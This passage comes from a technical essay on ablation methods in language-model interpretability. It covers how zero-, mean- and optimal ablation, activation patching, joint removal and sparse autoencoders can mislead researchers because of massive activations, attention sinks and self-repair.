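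They also reset one weight, a gain in a normalisation step, to its initial value, which raised perplexity to 83,224. This probably amplified channel 2100 more than tenfold rather than removing it. RMSNorm gains normally start at 1, and multiplying this one by 10 gave a perplexity of only 4,363, so the learned gain was probably below 0.1.

Their evidence for regions specific to one language is much better. For Russian, they selected the highest-scoring weights that were not also among the highest or lowest for the other five training languages. Zeroing these weights raised perplexity from 12.1 to 41.4 in Russian and from 9.4 to 22.6 in the closely related Ukrainian, but by less than 10% in nine other languages. This experiment could have shown that the weights were not specific to Russian, whereas damage to every language at once cannot show whether the weights are specific to language or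 support the model's processing in general.

A component that supplies a constant signal that later layers rely on can also mislead researchers who study a model's internal states. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing only the MLP's contribution to the BOS token at the layers where massive activations emerge eliminated both attention sinks and compression, a loss of variety among the token vectors in the middle layers. This one local change alters the behavior of hundreds of later heads, so a researcher studying any of them could wrongly conclude that the early MLP performs that head's function.

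### What zero-ablation and mean-ablation each measure

A defender of zero-ablation could fairly reply that a constant can be an essential part of a computation. If a component's value is

$$A(x) = \mu + v(x)$$

where $\mu$ is its average and $v(x)$ is the part that depends on the text, zero-ablation removes both parts and mean-ablation removes only $v(x)$. Zero-ablation therefore tests whether the model needs the component at all, and mean-ablation tests whether the model uses its variation. Llama-2's massive activations fail the first test and pass the second, because the model needs their size but hardly uses their variation.

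Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on the purpose. Zero-ablation is the right test for an engineer who wants to delete a weight, because a deleted weight contributes nothing. But its results should not be treated as evidence about what information a component carries. To learn where a model stores the name "Mary", a researcher needs to know which components vary with the name.

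Sun, Canziani and colleagues showed that normalisation leaves almost no variation for later blocks to use, which is why a mean can replace a massive activation so well.

#### Choosing the average

The effect of mean-ablation depends on which texts and positions go into the average. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that mean- and resample-ablation remove only information that varies across the chosen texts. Every prompt in the indirect-object task is an English sentence about two people. A component that signals "this is English" would have nearly the same output on all of them, so mean-ablation would barely change it. This is useful to a researcher who wants to isolate the choice between names, but the small effect of the ablation doesn't show that the model could do without the component.

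Averaging over positions can make mean-ablation nearly the same as zero-ablation. Suppose a channel is 2,600 at the first token and about 0 at the other 1,023 tokens. Its mean over all positions is about 2.5, and replacing the first token's value with 2.5 would destroy the massive activation. Owen and colleagues avoided this by calculating separate means for first tokens and later ones. For the same reason, resample-ablation should replace a first token's value with one from another text's first token.

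### Deletion, spoofing and optimal ablation

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of what the component computed about the text. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make the model process the text as if it were a different text or put the model in a state that never occurred in training. Only deletion measures how important the component's information is.

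Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the component with the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output, $M_A(x,a)$ is the output with component $A$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. No replacement that ignores the text can do less damage on average than $a^*$. The expected damage from a random replacement is an average over constants, each of which does at least as much damage as $a^*$.

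"Optimal ablation for interpretability" compares ablation methods on the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small in the indirect object identification task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero-ablation, 33.0% as much as mean-ablation and 17.7% as much as resample-ablation. By this measure, about nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component comes from using zero as the replacement value.

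They also compared each method with a more careful test, which replaces a component's value with the value it takes when the names in the sentence are changed. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was closest to this test's, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean-ablation and 0.59 for zero-ablation.

Optimal ablation takes more compute, because researchers have to find each constant by gradient descent. The best constant also depends on which other components are missing, so the method doesn't work with search algorithms that test thousands of removals one after another. Some spoofing can remain if every possible value carries some signal.

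Optimal ablation also can't detect when a model depends on an activation's constant value. Replacing Llama-2's massive activations with their means does no harm, so replacing them with the best possible constants can't do more harm than that. A researcher who used only optimal ablation would miss that zeroing these activations destroys the model's performance.

### Components that look useless

Ablation can also miss components that matter. Kadem and Zheng trace this problem to the assumption that removing component A has the same effect whether or not component B is present. For example, removing the three name movers in GPT-2 small does little harm, but Gong and colleagues found that removing them together with their eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals combined.

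Self-repair can also hide much of the damage to a component. When Gupta and colleagues coarsely rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits but the model's score fell by only 0.54. Using the fall in the score to measure what the heads had lost would underestimate the loss by a factor of three.

#### Removing components jointly

The obvious remedy is to remove components together, but the number of combinations grows quickly with group size. Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million groups of three.

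Gong and colleagues reduce the cost by starting from a set $S$ of components already known to matter. They ablate each remaining component $u$ twice, once with $S$ in place and once without it, and calculate how much its effect grows:

$$\text{score}_u = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed alone})$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output. A backup has a small effect in the intact model and a larger one once $S$ is gone. A useless component has no effect in either case. They also prove that measurements of single components in the intact model cannot always tell the two apart.

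In GPT-2 small, this score ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to 40%, worse than chance. The method therefore finds the backups of a particular circuit, not just heads that matter more in a damaged model. However, the researcher must already know $S$, and ablation may have missed the components in $S$ too.

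Holding the other components at their original values after removing one shows whether they had compensated for the removal, but it may cause extra harm.

### When measures of damage disagree

In Subramanian and colleagues' super-weight experiments, OLMo-7B still answered 60.5% of four-choice science questions correctly after its perplexity rose about 4,400-fold. OLMo-1B ended up with a similar perplexity, but its accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, so one measure can't be used to predict the other.

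Wesel found a similar contradiction in a mixture-of-experts Qwen3 model. With its three super weights removed, the model answered a question about a restaurant with "Oh Oh" and a long string of asterisks, yet it scored above chance on 570 MMLU questions. Wesel scored those questions by comparing only the logits of the letters A, B, C and D, so the model did not have to generate text.

Four-choice accuracy can stay high after a catastrophic ablation because it depends only on the order of four scores. Suppose the correct letter has a logit of 5, the other three letters have logits of 3 or 4, and the ablation gives a meaningless token a logit of 20. The model still gets the multiple-choice question right, but when it can output any token, the correct letter has a probability of about one in three million, a loss of 15 nats.

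Wesel suggests that the damaged model may still do some of the relevant computation. On this reasonable reading, multiple-choice accuracy shows that some knowledge remains, while perplexity and samples of free writing show whether the model can still express it.

A drop in accuracy can also exaggerate how much ability a model has lost. When Zhang and colleagues removed a region specific to Arabic, accuracy on an Arabic test fell from 25.6% to 1.5%. But they had excluded questions whose correct answer was A, and the removal raised the model's average probability for A from 0.36 to 0.64. A model that nearly always chooses A would score close to zero on the remaining questions, whatever it knew. The result shows that the removal strongly changed the model's Arabic answers, but not that the model forgot Arabic.

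### How the problem enters common methods

#### Circuit discovery

Researchers who look for circuits usually score components on one task and keep those that matter most. This method favours components that matter for every task.

Li and Subramani found many such components. With one of their two scoring methods, circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks included head 10 of layer 4, an attention sink.

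Most of the shared components were MLP blocks, not sinks. The main conclusions also held when Li and Subramani used mean-ablation, which preserves a component's average output, so constant outputs can't be the full explanation. Many MLP blocks must compute something that varies with the text and that every task needs.

A common control for ablating a circuit is to remove the same number of components at random. This comparison shows whether the circuit matters, but not whether it is specific to the task, because a random set will usually miss the few components that all tasks depend on. Testing for specificity requires removing the same circuit and measuring performance on other tasks.

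The choice of ablation method can also change the conclusions drawn about a published circuit. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They differed, for instance, in whether they removed whole components or single connections, and in which tokens they changed.

Li and Janson compared automatically optimised circuits for the indirect-object task with the circuit that researchers had worked out by hand. With ablation methods other than optimal ablation, optimised circuits with fewer connections came 84% to 85% closer to the full model's output than the hand-made one, which makes the hand-made circuit look poor. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% closer.

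#### Activation patching

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", then repeats the second run with one component's value copied from the first. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component probably carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions.

Patching activations between similar prompts largely avoids the problem of constant supports, because the sink token has nearly the same massive activations in both runs and copying them changes almost nothing. For the same reason, patching can't show that the model needs these activations.

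*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two common ways to make the second prompt, replacing the key words and adding random noise to them. In GPT-2 XL, adding noise made the middle MLP layers look two to five times as important for recalling facts as replacing the words did.

Noise probably disrupts the model as well as removing information. In the indirect-object task, the name mover heads normally place 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. With noise, they placed 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that normally guide them recovered the whole score after word replacement, but only about half of it after noise. If the noisy word is also the first token, the noise might disturb the attention sink, though this study did not test that.

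Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words. This requires researchers to find pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens, which is difficult for behaviours less regular than naming a city. The result also depends on which word they replace. Replacing the repeated name revealed only one of the three name movers, while changing the other occurrences of the names revealed all three with almost every technique.

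They also recommend measuring the difference between two logits instead of the probability of the correct answer, because probability can hide components that work against that answer. In one test, the correct name's probability was already 0.03 before patching. Patching head 10 of layer 11, which suppresses the name, lowered it by 0.022. This drop was below the study's detection threshold, even though it was most of the probability that remained.

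They advise patching single layers before groups, and warn that groups can exaggerate how localised a function is. Patching groups of 3, 5 or 10 MLP layers gave peak effects 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. But if neighbouring layers share a function, single-layer patching will understate its effect, just as single ablations do.

Their plots also include the first MLP of GPT-2, which had a large effect on recalling facts. They set it aside because it has a large effect on everything. A reader who didn't know this might conclude from the plot that GPT-2 looks up landmarks in its first layer.

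#### Pruning scores

Pruning methods often rank weights by their size or, as Zhang and colleagues did, by weight times gradient. Both rankings can overlook parts whose removal is catastrophic, such as super weights and critical neurons.

Even a pruning score that correctly identifies important weights is a poor guide to which weights to train. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B on science questions, and accuracy fell from 60.7% to 26.3%. Training 4,096 random weights in the down-projections raised accuracy from the same baseline to 64.2%. Most of the 4,096 largest weights are probably not super weights, so the result is better evidence about large weights in general than about super weights.

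Importance scores can still be useful when their interpretation is wrong. Zhang and colleagues froze the top 5% of weights by importance while training Llama-2-7B on Arabic. The model learned Arabic as well as it did without freezing and forgot much less Chinese, with a Chinese perplexity of 91 instead of 563. Protecting these weights makes sense whether they store grammar or only support the rest of the model.

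#### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct a model's activation vectors from a small number of active features. Training usually minimises the squared error, so vectors with very large entries influence it far more than others.

Suppose a text has 1,024 tokens and the model has 4,096 channels. The first token has massive activations of 2,600 and −1,500, and every other entry is around 0.2. The first token's squared length is about 9 million, while the other 1,023 tokens together have about 168,000. An autoencoder that reconstructed the first token perfectly and returned zeros for the rest would account for 98% of the total squared length without learning anything about the text.

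Rescaling all vectors by one factor doesn't solve this. If the factor makes the average squared length 1, an ordinary token in this example has a length of only 0.14.

Developers therefore leave such tokens out of the training data. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, excludes the BOS token, end-of-text tokens and padding. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) describes the same practice. Excluding these tokens works for Gemma 2, whose massive activations occur only at the BOS token. It would miss some massive activations in Llama-2-7B, where they also occur at the first period or newline, and in Mixtral-8x7B, where they occur even at words such as "and".

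Excluding the BOS token from an autoencoder's training data can cause problems when researchers test the autoencoder by putting its reconstructions back into the model. The autoencoder might not reconstruct the massive activations at that token. If it doesn't, the test includes an accidental catastrophic ablation, and a good autoencoder could score very badly. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the original vector in place at sink tokens, but then the autoencoder's features don't account for what happens at those tokens.

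The same precaution works for ordinary ablations. A researcher can remove a component at every token, then repeat the ablation but leave the component intact at the sink tokens. If the damage disappears in the second run, it came from removing the component at the sink tokens. This test requires finding the sink tokens in each model first.

### Reading the results for four components

Suppose a researcher wants to know which parts of a model perform addition. The table shows four hypothetical components. Each cell gives two increases in loss, in nats, the first on addition problems and the second on ordinary text. In the joint test, the researcher mean-ablates each component together with the one most similar to it. Removing that similar component alone is harmless.

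| Component | Zero-ablation | Mean-ablation | Joint mean-ablation | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.2 / 7.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | Constant support that the whole model needs |
| B | 2.1 / 1.8 | 1.9 / 1.6 | 1.9 / 1.6 | Varying computation that many tasks need |
| C | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.3 / 0.0 | Performs addition, but its partner can replace it |
| D | 2.0 / 0.0 | 1.9 / 0.0 | 1.9 / 0.0 | Performs addition and has no replacement |

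A researcher who used only zero-ablation and tested only addition would rank the components A, B, D, C. But A and B are not specific to addition, while C, ranked last, is. Mean-ablation rules out A, and the test on ordinary text rules out B. Only joint removal reveals C's role in addition.

To finish testing C, the researcher should remove it while holding its partner's output at its original value. If the loss on addition stays near zero, that output was already sufficient without C. If the loss rises towards 2.3, the partner had changed its output to compensate for the removal.

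A component that scored zero in every column could be useless, but it might also have a different partner or matter only on other kinds of text.

### From small models to large ones

Researchers developed many of these methods on GPT-2 small, which takes little compute to study and has well-known circuits. Zeroing massive activations is almost harmless in GPT-2 but ruins Llama-2-7B's performance. A researcher could therefore use zero-ablation on GPT-2 for years without seeing this problem, then misread their first result from a Llama model. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which massive activations are harmful to remove.

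Self-repair creates a different problem. When Gupta and colleagues damaged the name-retrieving heads in Pythia-410M and Pythia-12B, the lost contribution was about the same, but the small model fully repaired the loss, while most of it reached the output in the large one. A researcher who ranked heads by the effect of damaging them would still conclude that these heads were useless in the small model and important in the large one.

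The published advice on these methods also comes mostly from small models. Zhang and Nanda tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, and Li and Subramani studied models of up to 4 billion. Joint removal becomes harder as models grow. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, about a fiftieth of the number in Llama-3.1-8B, so an exhaustive search for backups may be feasible only in the smaller model.
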